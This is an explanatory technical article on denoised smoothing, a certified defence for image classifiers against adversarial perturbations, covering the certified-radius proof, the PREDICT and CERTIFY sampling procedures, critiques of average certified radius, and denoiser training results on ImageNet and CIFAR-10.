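# Denoised Smoothing: Certified Defence Against Adversarial Examples and the Errors of Its Noise Estimates

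## What the defence promises and how its parts fit together

Denoised smoothing defends an image classifier against inputs that an attacker has altered to cause wrong answers. The defender makes many copies of an image, adds random noise to each, cleans each copy with a noise-removing network (the denoiser), passes the results to an ordinary classifier, and returns the most common class. The frequency of that class also determines a certified radius, a distance from the image within which no alteration can change the answer. This guarantee has a small probability of being wrong, which the defender chooses in advance. *Denoised Smoothing* (Salman, Sun and colleagues, 2020) introduced the method to give existing classifiers such a guarantee without retraining them.

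### Small changes and how to measure them

An adversarial perturbation is a small change that an attacker makes to an input so that a classifier labels it wrongly. *Denoised smoothing*, a Microsoft blog post by Salman, Sun and colleagues about their paper, gives the example of an elephant grazing in a field. A classifier recognises the elephant easily, but gives the wrong class after an attacker alters a few pixels, even though the picture looks the same to a person.

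Attackers usually find such changes by following the classifier's gradient. They compute how changing each pixel value would affect the classifier's error, then move every value slightly in the direction that raises the error. If the image is now farther from the original than an agreed distance, they pull it back within that distance. They repeat these steps hundreds or thousands of times.

The agreed distance here is the ℓ2 norm, the ordinary Euclidean length of the perturbation: the square root of the sum of the squared changes in every value of the image. A colour image of 224 by 224 pixels has 150,528 values, three per pixel. Researchers in this field usually scale these values to lie between 0 and 1. Image files normally store each value as one of 256 levels, so the smallest possible step is 1/255. A change of one step in every value has norm √150,528 / 255, or about 1.5, and no viewer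 would notice it. An attacker can also make larger changes to fewer values without increasing the norm. *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing* (Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter, 2019) gives three examples of what a perturbation of norm 1.0 could do: change one pixel by 255 levels, 100 pixels by 25, or 1,000 pixels by 8.

Most published results are for a norm of 0.5. Spread evenly over a 224-by-224 image, a perturbation of this size changes each value by a third of one level. Attacks of this size still often reduce the accuracy of modern undefended classifiers to near 0%, as Carlini, Tramèr and colleagues (2022) note in *(Certified!!) Adversarial Robustness for Free!*.

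The norm only approximates whether two pictures look the same to a person. Rando, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, describe robustness within such a ball as necessary but not sufficient for robustness in general. A classifier that fails under a change of length 0.5 is plainly fragile, but one that withstands it may still fail when someone rotates the picture slightly, because even a small rotation can produce a change with a very large norm.

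### Why defences that passed their tests kept failing

The evidence for most proposed defences comes from tests in which the designers attack their own system with known methods and report how often it still answers correctly. *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (Athalye, Carlini and Wagner, 2018) examined nine such defences from that year's ICLR, a leading machine-learning conference. Seven worked by leaving the attacker without a usable gradient, for instance through randomness or operations that have no derivative. This stalled the attacker's search for adversarial perturbations but did not remove them. Better search methods broke six of the seven defences completely and the other in part.

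One of their methods applies directly to a denoiser placed in front of a classifier. Because the denoised image closely resembles its input, the attacker can run the denoiser normally on the forward pass and treat it as if it left the image unchanged when computing the gradient. The resulting gradient is slightly wrong but usually good enough for the attack.

Testing has improved since then but has not settled the matter. By 2020 nearly all new defences came with tests against adaptive attacks, which are built for the particular defence. In *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses*, Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues (2020) still circumvented all thirteen defences they selected. Designers had often reused an attack that broke some earlier defence without refitting it to their own. Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues held that this refitting cannot be automated, but language models have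 begun to weaken that claim. In *AutoAdvExBench*, Carlini, Rando and colleagues (2025) had language models attack published defences without human help, and the model that did best on real research code broke 21% of them.

DiffPure, the empirical defence that most resembles denoised smoothing, was also broken. It adds noise to an input and then removes it with a diffusion model to try to remove the attack, but it has no certificate. Its designers reported an accuracy under attack of 70.64% on CIFAR-10, a standard set of small photographs in ten classes, according to *Demystifying Adversarial Robustness in Diffusion Models* (2025). *Shared Vulnerabilities in Robustness-Optimized Defenses* (2026) shows that attacks that treat the denoiser as if it did nothing work badly against DiffPure, because diffusion purifiers change even clean images considerably. Attackers therefore computed the gradient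 through the whole denoising chain, and the survey *Adversarial Diffusion Across Modalities* (2026) lists such attacks as having broken diffusion-based defences.

Athalye and colleagues pointed out that an attacker needs only one successful attack, while a defender must show that none exists. A certificate can show this for a stated region, which tests cannot do. It covers every perturbation shorter than the certified radius, including those from attacks nobody has invented yet and from attackers who know every weight in the network.

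*Laundering AI Authority with Adversarial Examples* (2026) objects that certified radii are typically smaller than perturbations a person would fail to notice, and that they take a lot of computation. The arithmetic above supports the first objection, since a radius of 0.5 is only a third of the length of a one-level change to every pixel value, which is invisible. Rando and colleagues call robustness to small norm-bounded perturbations "largely unsolved" even as a toy problem, and a certificate shows exactly how much of that problem a given classifier has solved.

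### The pipeline

For an image $x$, the defender proceeds as follows.

1. Add Gaussian noise to a copy of $x$: an independent random number for every value, drawn from a bell curve with mean zero and standard deviation σ, the noise level.
2. Run the denoiser $D$ on the noisy copy.
3. Give the denoised copy to the ordinary classifier $f$ and record the class.
4. Repeat with fresh noise, about a hundred times for an answer alone and often 100,000 times for a certificate.
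5. Return the class with the most votes, or abstain if its lead is too thin to trust.

In symbols, the defence approximates

$$g(x) = \arg\max_c \; \mathbb{P}\big[f(D(x+\delta)) = c\big], \qquad \delta \sim \mathcal{N}(0, \sigma^2 I).$$

The denoiser and the ordinary classifier together form the base classifier, which classifies each noisy copy. The function $g$ is the smoothed classifier. Nobody can compute its probabilities exactly for a neural network, so the defender estimates them from the vote, which introduces the small probability of error. Cohen and colleagues set this probability of error at 0.1% in most of their experiments.

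Voting over noisy copies is called randomized smoothing, and it predates denoised smoothing. It needs a base classifier that recognises noisy images, and ordinary classifiers do not. At σ = 0.25, the noise on a 224-by-224 image has a norm of about 97, and because the noise perturbs so many values, its norm is almost never much smaller. Noisy images therefore lie far from all the images in a training set of clean photographs. Salman and colleagues illustrate the effect with six noisy copies of the elephant. An off-the-shelf classifier labels four of them "cup" and two "elephant", so the vote returns "cup". When a denoiser processes the copies first, the classifier labels four "elephant" and two "cup", so the vote returns "elephant".

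Measurements on ImageNet, a collection of photographs in 1,000 classes, agree with the cartoon. Salman and colleagues smoothed a ResNet-50, a standard image network, without a denoiser and could certify correct answers at radius 0.5 for 4% of test images. Putting a denoiser in front of the same unchanged network raised this to 33%.

Cohen and colleagues had done better still, at 49%, by training the network itself on noisy images. But many defenders cannot or will not train the network. A company that sells image classification may not want to maintain a second model alongside its ordinary one, and its customers have no access to the model. Salman and colleagues applied their defence to four commercial services, from Microsoft, Google, Amazon and Clarifai, just by sending them denoised images.

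### What the denoiser is there to remove

In denoised smoothing, the denoiser only has to remove the Gaussian noise that the defender has just added. The defender knows the distribution of that noise and can generate unlimited examples of it for training. The attacker's perturbation may survive denoising intact. Many of the broken defences tried to remove the perturbation itself, which is harder. *Shared Vulnerabilities in Robustness-Optimized Defenses* reports that purifiers rarely restore the original clean input even when they weaken an attack.

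The protection comes from taking a vote over noisy copies of the image. The noisy copies of the clean image form a cloud of points, and those of the attacked image form a second cloud of the same shape, centred a short distance away. With σ = 0.5 and a perturbation of norm 0.25, the clouds share about 80% of their mass. Whatever function the defender applies to the points, any class's share of the vote can therefore differ between the clouds by at most about 20 percentage points. If "elephant" wins 75% of the vote on the clean image, it must win at least about 55% on the attacked one, so the prediction stays the same. Cohen and colleagues proved the tightest possible bound of this kind, in which the certified radius grows with σ and with the winner's share of the vote.

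A good denoiser helps by raising that share. If the denoised copies look like the original photograph, an accurate classifier will label nearly all of them correctly.

### Diffusion models as denoisers

The denoisers in most current versions are diffusion models, the kind of network behind many image generators. Training one begins with a clean image $x$ and a randomly chosen timestep $t$, which fixes how much noise to add. The noisy image is

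$$x_t = \sqrt{\alpha_t}\, x + \sqrt{1-\alpha_t}\, \varepsilon,$$

where ε is standard Gaussian noise and $\alpha_t$ falls from near 1 towards 0 as $t$ grows, so that late timesteps are almost pure noise. The network receives $x_t$ and $t$ and has to predict ε; training reduces the squared difference between the prediction and the noise actually added. A prediction of the noise is also a prediction of the clean image, because the equation gives either one from the other. To generate a new picture, the model starts from pure noise and works back through the timesteps, removing a little at a time. Denoised smoothing has no use for the generating. It needs only the single skill that training instils, estimating which part of a noisy image is noise. Carlini and colleagues showed in 2022 that publicly available diffusion models do this better than denoisers built for the purpose, and *Dual Randomized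 Smoothing* (2025) still builds its base classifiers on them.

### Three measures of accuracy

Papers on this defence report three accuracies. Unsmoothed accuracy is the accuracy of the ordinary classifier alone on clean images, without noise or voting. Clean accuracy is the smoothed classifier's accuracy on unattacked images. Certified accuracy at radius $r$ is the share of test images that the smoothed classifier gets right with a certified radius of at least $r$.

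Suppose a defender runs ten test images through the pipeline:

| Images | Smoothed classifier's answer | Certified radius | Counts towards clean accuracy | Counts towards certified accuracy at 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 to 5 | right | between 0.55 and 0.90 | yes | yes |
| 6 and 7 | right | 0.40 and 0.20 | yes | no |
| 8 | right, with 46% of the vote | none | yes | no |
| 9 | wrong | 0.60 | no | no |
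| 10 | abstains | none | no | no |

Clean accuracy is 80%. Certified accuracy is 50% at radius 0.5 and 60% at radius 0.25, where image 6 is also counted. Image 9 has a valid certificate, but the classifier's answer is wrong. A certificate guarantees only that no small perturbation will change the answer, so test labels are needed to check whether the answer is correct.

Certified accuracy at radius 0 need not equal clean accuracy, as image 8 shows. The right class came first, but the usual procedure issues a radius only to a class with more than half the vote. The two measures can even move in opposite directions. *Adaptive Diffusion Denoised Smoothing* (2025) tested methods that classify each noisy copy several times and take a small vote among the results. Going from one inner vote to five raised certified accuracy at radius 0 and lowered clean accuracy. Carlini and colleagues do not distinguish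 the two measures and give the same figures under both names.

Their ImageNet system shows typical gaps between the measures. The ordinary classifier has an unsmoothed accuracy of 88.6%. With noise at σ = 0.25 and the denoiser added, clean accuracy is 82.8%, and certified accuracy at radius 0.5 is 71.1%. The first drop, of about six points, comes from noise that the denoiser could not undo. The second, of nearly twelve, comes from images that the system classifies correctly but cannot certify at that radius.

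### Bad noise estimates and false certificates

No denoiser recovers the added noise exactly. Its errors stay in the image that the classifier receives, either as leftover noise or as missing or altered content. Hedayatnia, Tavassolipour and colleagues (2025), in *Robustifying Diffusion-Denoised Smoothing Against Covariate Shift*, trace a loss of certified accuracy to these errors. They also note that the guarantee remains valid with a denoiser in front of the classifier. This is true however bad the denoiser is, because the theorem of Cohen and colleagues holds for any base classifier, and here the base classifier includes the denoiser. The defender counts the classes predicted after denoising, so the votes already reflect the denoiser's errors. If those errors scatter the votes, the certified radius shrinks or the system abstains.

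A system can have a large certified radius and still be almost always wrong. If the denoiser returned the same grey square for every input, the classifier would give every noisy copy of every image the same label. The vote would be unanimous, so the certified radius would be as large as the number of copies allows. The certificate would also be true, because no perturbation could change the label. But on ImageNet, which has 1,000 classes, the system would be right about one time in a thousand.

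A false certificate must have another cause, such as a mistake in the statistics or adding less noise than the σ in the formula, which would make the computed radius too large.

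## Computing a certified radius from votes

The certified radius of an image depends on three numbers: the noise level σ, the probability $p_A$ that the base classifier gives a noisy copy the most common class A, and the probability $p_B$ that it gives the runner-up class B. Cohen and colleagues proved that the smoothed classifier still returns A after any perturbation shorter than

$$R = \frac{\sigma}{2}\left(\Phi^{-1}(p_A) - \Phi^{-1}(p_B)\right).$$

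Here Φ is the cumulative distribution function of the standard bell curve, so Φ(z) is the probability that a random draw falls below z. Its inverse, Φ⁻¹, turns a probability into a position on the curve, measured in standard deviations from the middle. For example, Φ⁻¹(0.5) is 0 and Φ⁻¹(0.975) is about 1.96. As the probability approaches 1, Φ⁻¹ grows without limit, and so does the radius.

The formula stays valid if the defender replaces $p_A$ with a lower bound and $p_B$ with an upper bound, although R then comes out smaller. The simplest upper bound on $p_B$ is $1-p_A$, because the runner-up cannot get more than everything the winner left over. Since Φ⁻¹(1 − p) = −Φ⁻¹(p), the formula shrinks to

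$$R = \sigma\,\Phi^{-1}(p_A).$$

At σ = 0.5, an image with $p_A$ = 0.99 has a certified radius of about 1.16. The radius falls to 0.82 at $p_A$ = 0.95, 0.42 at $p_A$ = 0.80, and zero at $p_A$ = 0.50.

### Why the worst case is a half-space

The proof assumes that the defender knows only $p_A$, and it considers the base classifier with that $p_A$ that would be easiest to attack. If even that classifier keeps its answer, the real one does too. Cohen and colleagues' argument for two classes goes as follows.

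1. The noisy copies of the image form one Gaussian cloud, centred on $x$, and those of the attacked image form a second, centred on $x+\delta$, where δ is the perturbation.
2. The base classifier answers A on some region of image space. That region holds a share $p_A$ of the first cloud. The worst region is the one that holds the smallest possible share of the second cloud.
3. To build it, start with the points that are rarest in the second cloud relative to the first, and keep adding points in that order until the region holds $p_A$ of the first cloud. No other region does worse. This is the Neyman–Pearson lemma, a result from 1933 about the best way to test which of two distributions produced a sample.
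4. For two Gaussian clouds of equal width, the ratio of the densities at a point $z$ is $\exp(a\,\delta^{T}z + b)$, where $a = 1/\sigma^2$ and $b$ does not depend on $z$. The ratio rises steadily in the direction of δ and is constant at right angles to it. The worst region is therefore a half-space, meaning everything on one side of a flat boundary perpendicular to δ.
5. To contain a share $p_A$ of the first cloud, the half-space must have its boundary at a distance σΦ⁻¹($p_A$) from $x$. The attacker moves the centre a distance ‖δ‖ straight towards the boundary. The share of A falls to $\Phi\left(\Phi^{-1}(p_A) - \|\delta\|/\sigma\right)$.
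6. This share is above one half exactly when ‖δ‖ is less than σΦ⁻¹($p_A$).

For σ = 0.5, a perturbation of norm 0.25 and a class with 75% of the vote, step 5 gives a worst-case vote share of about 57%. The cruder argument from overlapping clouds gave 55%.

With more than two classes, the worst base classifier also places the runner-up, B, in a half-space, on the side the attacker moves towards. B's share can then rise to $\Phi\left(\Phi^{-1}(p_B) + \|\delta\|/\sigma\right)$. Setting this equal to A's reduced share and solving for $\|\delta\|$ gives the full formula, including its factor of one half.

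The half-space classifier also shows that no formula can certify a larger radius from $p_A$ and $p_B$ alone. It is consistent with both probabilities, and a perturbation just longer than $R$, pointed at its boundary, changes its answer. Such a classifier exists for every direction, so the perturbations that $p_A$ and $p_B$ alone can certify as harmless form exactly a Euclidean ball of radius $R$. Earlier proofs for the same kind of smoothing, one based on differential privacy and one on information theory, gave smaller radii.

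A real network may be more robust than the worst case. Cohen and colleagues constructed a base classifier whose smoothed version gives the same answer everywhere, although the theorem certifies only an arbitrarily small radius around one of its inputs. At the other extreme, the certified radius for a two-class linear classifier is the exact distance to the boundary. To test a neural network, they attacked a smoothed ImageNet classifier on correctly classified, certified images. They found a wrong answer within 1.5 times the certified radius for 17% of the images, and within twice the radius for 53%. For at least half of these images, then, the certified radius was more than half the distance to the nearest wrong answer.

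### Why a denoiser needs no new proof

The theorem's proof uses only the probability of each answer under Gaussian noise, so the base classifier can be a denoiser followed by a classifier, and it can even make random choices. Salman and colleagues therefore applied the formula unchanged. Carlini and colleagues did the same with a diffusion model, which is far larger than any network that other certification methods can analyse layer by layer.

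Salman and colleagues also point to a second proof, which bounds how fast the smoothed classifier can change. If $p_c(x)$ is the probability of class $c$ at image $x$, then $\Phi^{-1}(p_c(x))$ changes by at most 1/σ for each unit that $x$ moves. In the worst case, the winner's value falls and the runner-up's rises at this rate, so the gap between them closes at 2/σ per unit. A gap of $\Phi^{-1}(p_A) - \Phi^{-1}(p_B)$ therefore takes a distance of R to close. This bound applies only to the smoothed classifier, so the certificate covers the combined system and not the ordinary classifier on its own.

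### PREDICT: an answer without a radius

Because the defender has to estimate $p_A$ from a finite vote, Cohen and colleagues supply one procedure for answering and another for certifying.

PREDICT compares the vote counts of the two most common classes among $n$ noisy copies. It returns the leading class if a fair coin would produce a split at least this uneven with probability α or less, and otherwise abstains. It returns a class other than the smoothed classifier's true answer with probability at most α. With α = 0.001 and all 100 votes going to two classes, PREDICT returns an answer for a split of 67 to 33 but abstains at 66 to 34.

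On ImageNet with σ = 0.25 and α = 0.001, PREDICT abstained on 12% of images with 100 copies, 4% with 1,000 and 1% with 10,000. Its accuracy rose only from 65% to 69%, because the smoothed classifier misclassifies most of the images on which PREDICT abstained with 100 copies.

An attacker can make PREDICT abstain even inside the certified radius. The theorem guarantees that A stays ahead of every other class there, but its lead may be tiny near the edge. For the image with $p_A$ = 0.99 and a radius of 1.16 at σ = 0.5, a perturbation of norm 1.0 can reduce A's share to about 63% in the worst case. The smoothed classifier still returns A, but PREDICT with 100 copies would abstain about four times in five. Cohen and colleagues note that a defender could certify a smaller radius within which A keeps a chosen margin. By the same half-space calculation, A keeps at least 75% of the vote within σ(Φ⁻¹(0.99)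 − Φ⁻¹(0.75)), which is about 0.83 here.

### CERTIFY: a class and a radius

CERTIFY uses two separate samples of noisy copies.

1. Draw a small sample, usually 100 copies, and take the class with the most votes as the candidate.
2. Draw a large new sample of $n$ copies, usually 100,000, and count the votes $k$ for the candidate.
3. Compute a lower bound $\underline{p_A}$ on the candidate's probability that holds with probability at least 1 − α.
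4. If $\underline{p_A}$ is above one half, return the candidate and the radius $\sigma\,\Phi^{-1}(\underline{p_A})$. Otherwise abstain.

The second sample has to be new. Suppose two classes each get exactly half of all possible noisy copies, so that neither should be certified. Either might still do unusually well in a given sample. If the defender looked at the votes and then used the same sample to test whichever class was ahead, either class could be falsely certified, and the probability of error could reach 2α. If the defender chooses the candidate beforehand, only that class can be falsely certified. When the class chosen from the small sample is wrong, it will normally fall below one half in the large sample, and CERTIFY will abstain rather than issue a false certificate.

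The lower bound in step 3 is the one-sided Clopper–Pearson bound, which statisticians have used for proportions since 1934. It is the value of $p$ at which a class with true probability $p$ would collect $k$ or more votes out of $n$ with probability exactly α:

$$\sum_{i=k}^{n} \binom{n}{i}\, p^{i} (1-p)^{n-i} = \alpha.$$

If the true $p_A$ were below this bound, a count of $k$ or more would be even less likely. Software computes the bound as a quantile of the beta distribution with parameters $k$ and $n-k+1$. *Enhanced Estimation Techniques for Certified Radii in Randomized Smoothing* (Liang, 2025) uses the same form. The calculation is exact for every sample size. The normal approximation is least reliable when nearly all votes agree, which is also when the radii are large.

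The α in CERTIFY limits the risk of error from the defender's own random draws and does not depend on the attacker's skill. At α = 0.001, CERTIFY has at most a one in a thousand chance, for each image, of returning a radius within which the smoothed classifier's prediction can change.

The risk accumulates over a test set, so up to ten false certificates would be expected on average among 10,000 test images. A published certified accuracy is therefore an estimate, and Cohen and colleagues call theirs "approximate". They also give a formula for converting it to a guaranteed minimum. For 500 test images, a measured certified accuracy of 49% and α = 0.001, that minimum is about 48%, with 99.9% confidence. They judged the difference negligible and reported the uncorrected numbers.

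### The ceiling set by the number of samples

Even a unanimous vote does not prove that $p_A$ is 1. If all $n$ copies receive class A, the Clopper–Pearson equation reduces to $p^n = \alpha$, so the lower bound is $\alpha^{1/n}$ and the largest radius the defender can certify is

$$R_{\max} = \sigma\,\Phi^{-1}\left(\alpha^{1/n}\right).$$

For α = 0.001, the table shows how sample size affects the certified radius of an image with 99% of the vote at σ = 0.5, and the maximum radius for any image.

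| Samples | Lower bound with 99% of votes | Radius at σ = 0.5 | Lower bound with all votes | Ceiling |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.911 | 0.675 | 0.9333 | 1.5σ |
| 1,000 | 0.976 | 0.989 | 0.9931 | 2.5σ |
| 10,000 | 0.987 | 1.106 | 0.99931 | 3.2σ |
| 100,000 | 0.989 | 1.145 | 0.999931 | 3.8σ |

For the image with 99% of the vote, 10,000 samples recover most of the true radius of 1.163, and the next 90,000 add about 0.04. Extra samples help more on images where the base classifier almost never errs, but even there the largest radius that can be certified grows slowly with the number of samples. Cohen and colleagues say that certifying a radius of 4σ takes roughly 100,000 samples, but their formula gives about 218,000.

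By comparison, a smaller α lowers the maximum certifiable radius only slightly. With 100,000 samples, reducing α from one in a thousand to one in a million lowers it from 3.8σ to 3.6σ.

The ceiling explains why almost every published curve of certified accuracy declines gradually as the radius grows and then drops straight to zero. At σ = 0.25 and 100,000 samples, the drop comes at about 0.95, so certified accuracy at radius 1.0 is zero for every network. Carlini and colleagues drew 100,000 samples per image on CIFAR-10 but only 10,000 on ImageNet, where α = 0.001 would put the ceiling at 3.2σ. They report a certified accuracy of 13.1% on ImageNet at radius 3.0, close to the ceiling of 3.2 at their largest noise level, σ = 1.0. An image counts at that radius only if at most three of its 10,000 votes go to other classes.

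### Bounding the runner-up separately

CERTIFY replaces $p_B$ with $1-p_A$, which can understate the radius. Cohen and colleagues chose this substitution because they found that the votes not cast for the top class usually go to a single runner-up, which makes $1-p_A$ close to the true $p_B$. When those votes are spread over many classes, the substitution understates the radius more. With $p_A$ = 0.80, $p_B$ = 0.05 and σ = 0.5, the full formula gives a radius of 0.62, and the substitution reduces it to 0.42.

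The short formula gives no certified radius when the winning class has half the vote or less. *Bridging the Theoretical Gap in Randomized Smoothing* (2025) notes that the full formula can still give one, and that its advantage grows with σ because more noise spreads the votes across more classes. In the earlier example, the right class got 46% of the vote for image 8. If the runner-up had 10%, the full formula would give a radius of about 0.30 at σ = 0.5, before any allowance for sampling error.

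The full formula needs more bounds to hold at the same time. In the standard correction that Liang describes, the defender divides α by the number of classes and bounds each class's probability at the resulting level. With 1,000 classes and α = 0.001, each bound may fail with a probability of at most one in a million. For an image with a unanimous vote, the maximum certified radius then falls slightly, to 3.6σ at 100,000 samples, while an image with scattered votes may gain a certificate. The defender has to choose between the two formulas before seeing the votes, or divide α between them too.

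### The average certified radius and its critics

Certified accuracy gives a different number at every radius. To compare systems by a single figure, many papers report the average certified radius (ACR), the mean radius over the test set, with every misclassified image counted as zero:

$$\text{ACR} = \frac{1}{m}\sum_{i=1}^{m} R(x_i)\,\mathbf{1}\left[g(x_i) = y_i\right].$$

Here $m$ is the number of test images and $y_i$ is the correct class of image $x_i$. The bracketed term is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. An image on which CERTIFY abstains also contributes zero.

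Sun, Mao and colleagues (2024), in *Average Certified Radius is a Poor Metric for Randomized Smoothing*, argue that researchers should stop using average certified radius (ACR). They surveyed papers at leading conferences from 2020 to 2024 and found ten that customised the model and claimed the best results to date. Seven of the ten based that claim on ACR alone and did not have higher certified accuracy at every radius.

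Part of their case uses a constant classifier, which gives every image the same label, as the system with the grey-square denoiser did. Every radius it certifies equals the sampling ceiling, so its ACR grows without limit as the defender draws more samples. They compare it with a classifier that reaches $p_A$ = 0.9 on every image, on a task with two equally common classes, at σ = 1 and α = 0.001. Which classifier has the higher ACR depends on the number of samples. The constant classifier is ahead with 50 samples (0.565 against 0.544), behind with 100 (0.750 against 0.756), and ahead again with 200 (0.913 against 0.909).

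A classifier that always gives the same answer is a bigger problem for this metric when there are few classes. On CIFAR-10 it is right a tenth of the time, so with 100,000 samples its average certified radius (ACR) would be a tenth of the maximum of 3.8σ, or about 0.38 at σ = 1.0. That is uncomfortably close to the 0.534 that Sun and colleagues measured for a network trained on noisy images in the ordinary way. On ImageNet its ACR would be only a thousandth of the maximum, too low to be mistaken for a defence.

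Their other objection applies to any dataset. Because Φ⁻¹ is steep near 1, raising $p_A$ from 0.99 to 0.999 adds about 0.7σ to an image's radius, about as much as raising it from 0 to 0.76 on another image. A designer who wants a high ACR therefore does best to push $p_A$ closer to 1 on easy images and neglect the hard ones.

To test this, Sun and colleagues deliberately discarded training images on which the network did badly under noise, showed it the easy ones more often, and searched for noise that would still fool it on those. The table compares their CIFAR-10 result at σ = 0.5 with ordinary training on noisy images and with CAT-RS, which had the highest ACR among the published methods they tested.

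| Training | ACR | Certified accuracy at 0 | At 0.5 | At 1.0 | At 1.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary noisy images | 0.562 | 68.7% | 45.7% | 23.7% | 9.4% |
| CAT-RS | 0.757 | 62.3% | 50.5% | 38.5% | 27.1% |
| Easy images favoured on purpose | 0.760 | 59.3% | 49.6% | 38.9% | 29.0% |

The deliberately unbalanced recipe reached the highest ACR, even though it discarded a fifth of the training images and certified the fewest images at radius 0. On ImageNet, a simpler version achieved 85% to 97% of the best specialised methods' gain in ACR over ordinary noisy training.

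Despite these figures, the gains in ACR have some value. CAT-RS certifies far more images at radius 1.0 than ordinary training does, and Sun and colleagues accept that the field has made progress at large radii. A defender who needs large radii and can tolerate errors on hard images may reasonably prefer CAT-RS. But ACR is a single average, so it cannot show that the gain at radius 1.0 came with a loss of six points at radius 0.

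As a replacement, they recommend reporting certified accuracy at each radius, using the best σ for that radius, when everyone uses the same $n$ and α. If these settings differ, they suggest publishing the distribution of $p_A$ over the test images, estimated from a large sample. Anyone can then calculate certified accuracy for another sample size without running the network again. For example, certifying a radius of 0.5 at σ = 1.0 with 100 samples and α = 0.01 requires a $p_A$ of about 0.81. For their CIFAR-10 network, 31.6% of test images reach that level, so that is the certified accuracy to expect on a device limited to 100 samples per image.

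## Training a denoiser for a classifier that stays fixed

When the defender cannot change the classifier, only a better denoiser can raise the winning class's share of the vote. Salman and colleagues trained denoisers to do this and compared two training goals. One was to make the denoised image close to the original, and the other was to make the classifier give it the same label as the original.

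### Two training losses

Training adjusts the denoiser's weights to reduce a number called the loss. The usual loss for image denoising is the mean squared error (MSE) between the denoised image and the clean one:

$$L_{\text{MSE}} = \mathbb{E}\,\|D(x+\delta) - x\|_2^2,$$

where the average runs over training images $x$ and random noise δ. It needs no labels and no classifier, so a defender can train one such denoiser and put it in front of any classifier.

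The second loss, which Salman and colleagues call the stability objective, includes the classifier:

$$L_{\text{Stab}} = \mathbb{E}\;\ell_{\text{CE}}\big(F(D(x+\delta)),\, f(x)\big).$$

Here $f(x)$ is the label that the classifier gives the clean image, and $F$ gives the classifier's probabilities for all classes. The cross-entropy $\ell_{\text{CE}}$ is the negative logarithm of the probability that $F$ assigns to that label for the denoised image. It is about 0.05 when that probability is 95% and 2.3 when it is 10%. The classifier's weights stay fixed throughout training.

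This loss needs no human labels either, because the classifier supplies the labels. If the classifier mislabels a clean photograph, the denoiser learns to reproduce the mistake. Salman and colleagues also trained denoisers on the true labels, which did about as well as the stability-trained ones and sometimes slightly worse.

They also combined the two losses, mainly to save time, by training a denoiser on squared error and then fine-tuning it on stability. On CIFAR-10, the smallest denoiser took 47 minutes to train on squared error with one GPU and about 20 minutes more to fine-tune, compared with nearly ten hours to train on stability from scratch. On ImageNet, training on squared error took about nine hours with four GPUs and fine-tuning took another 36 to 42 hours, so they did not attempt stability training from scratch.

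### Why a close reconstruction can still get the wrong label

Squared error weights every pixel value equally, but a classifier is far more sensitive to some changes than to others, with adversarial perturbations as the extreme case. A perturbation of norm 0.5 can fool an undefended classifier, and its squared norm is only 0.25. The noise added to a 224-by-224 image at σ = 0.25 has a squared norm of about 9,400, so a denoiser could remove more than 99.99% of the noise by this measure and still leave an error as large as that perturbation. The error will rarely point in such a damaging direction by chance, but training on squared error doesn't specifically discourage it.

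At σ = 1.0, Salman and colleagues' fine-tuned denoiser led to higher certified accuracy than the denoiser trained only on squared error, even though its output could look worse. It left strange artefacts on a picture of an elephant, while the other denoiser gave a cleaner-looking picture.

Liu, Zhang and Xiong (2019) studied this conflict mathematically in *On The Classification-Distortion-Perception Tradeoff*. They considered every possible way of restoring a degraded signal, with one limit on the average distortion and another on how far the restored signals as a group may differ statistically from the originals. They proved that the lowest error rate a fixed two-class classifier can reach within these limits never rises when either limit is loosened. Requiring closer reconstruction can therefore reduce accuracy, but the theorem does not establish by how much, and in some cases the reduction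 could be zero.

Liu and colleagues also proved that restoration cannot add information about the class, so the best possible classifier for the restored signal makes at least as many errors as the best possible classifier for the degraded one. They therefore recommend training a classifier directly on degraded examples if the form of the degradation is known, as Cohen and colleagues did with Gaussian noise. For a classifier that has to stay fixed, they recommend choosing the restoration method by the resulting classification error, as training with the stability loss does.

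### One denoiser for each noise level

Salman and colleagues trained a separate denoiser for each σ and certified with the same σ. The right correction depends on the noise level. Suppose pixel values have a standard deviation of 0.25, and the denoiser can only shrink each noisy value towards the average. To minimise squared error, it should keep a fraction $0.25^2/(0.25^2+\sigma^2)$ of each noisy value's deviation from the average. That fraction is one half at σ = 0.25, one fifth at σ = 0.5 and one seventeenth at σ = 1.0. A denoiser tuned to σ = 0.25 would leave too much noise at σ = 0.5, and one tuned to σ = 0.5 would erase real detail at σ = 0.25.

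Real denoisers also use neighbouring pixels, but the same choice arises. A defender who wants to compare three noise levels therefore has to train three denoisers, whereas one diffusion model can handle all three because it takes the noise level as an input.

### White-box and black-box access

To train on the stability loss, the defender has to know how the loss changes with the denoiser's weights. By the chain rule, this is the product of how the denoised image changes with the weights and how the loss changes with the denoised image. The defender can always compute the first factor, but the second requires the gradient through the classifier.

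A company that protects its own model has white-box access, meaning it can see the classifier's weights and compute this gradient exactly. A customer who can only send images and read the answers has black-box access. For black-box access, Salman and colleagues trained the denoiser with surrogate classifiers whose weights were available, then placed it in front of the classifier they wanted to protect.

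On CIFAR-10, the protected classifier was a ResNet-110, and the surrogates were 14 networks of other designs. To work well with the ResNet-110, a denoiser trained from scratch on stability needed all 14 surrogates, especially at high noise levels. A denoiser trained first on squared error and then fine-tuned needed only one. On ImageNet, fine-tuning with a ResNet-18 or a ResNet-34 gave roughly the same certified accuracy when the denoiser was used with a ResNet-50. This was an easy test of transfer because the three networks share a design and a training set.

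### Results on ImageNet and CIFAR-10

The table gives certified accuracy for the ResNet-50 on ImageNet and the ResNet-110 on CIFAR-10. Salman and colleagues drew 10,000 noisy copies per image with α = 0.001 and reported the best result at each radius. The last column is for a classifier trained on noisy images by Cohen and colleagues' method.

| Dataset and radius | No denoiser | Black-box | White-box | Classifier trained on noise |
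|---|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet, 0.25 | 32% | 48% | 50% | 62% |
| ImageNet, 0.5 | 4% | 31% | 33% | 52% |
| ImageNet, 1.0 | 0% | 12% | 14% | 39% |
| CIFAR-10, 0.25 | 7% | 45% | 56% | 59% |
| CIFAR-10, 0.5 | 3% | 20% | 41% | 45% |
| CIFAR-10, 1.0 | 0% | 13% | 19% | 21% |

(The 52% is slightly above the 49% that Cohen and colleagues reported for the same radius.)

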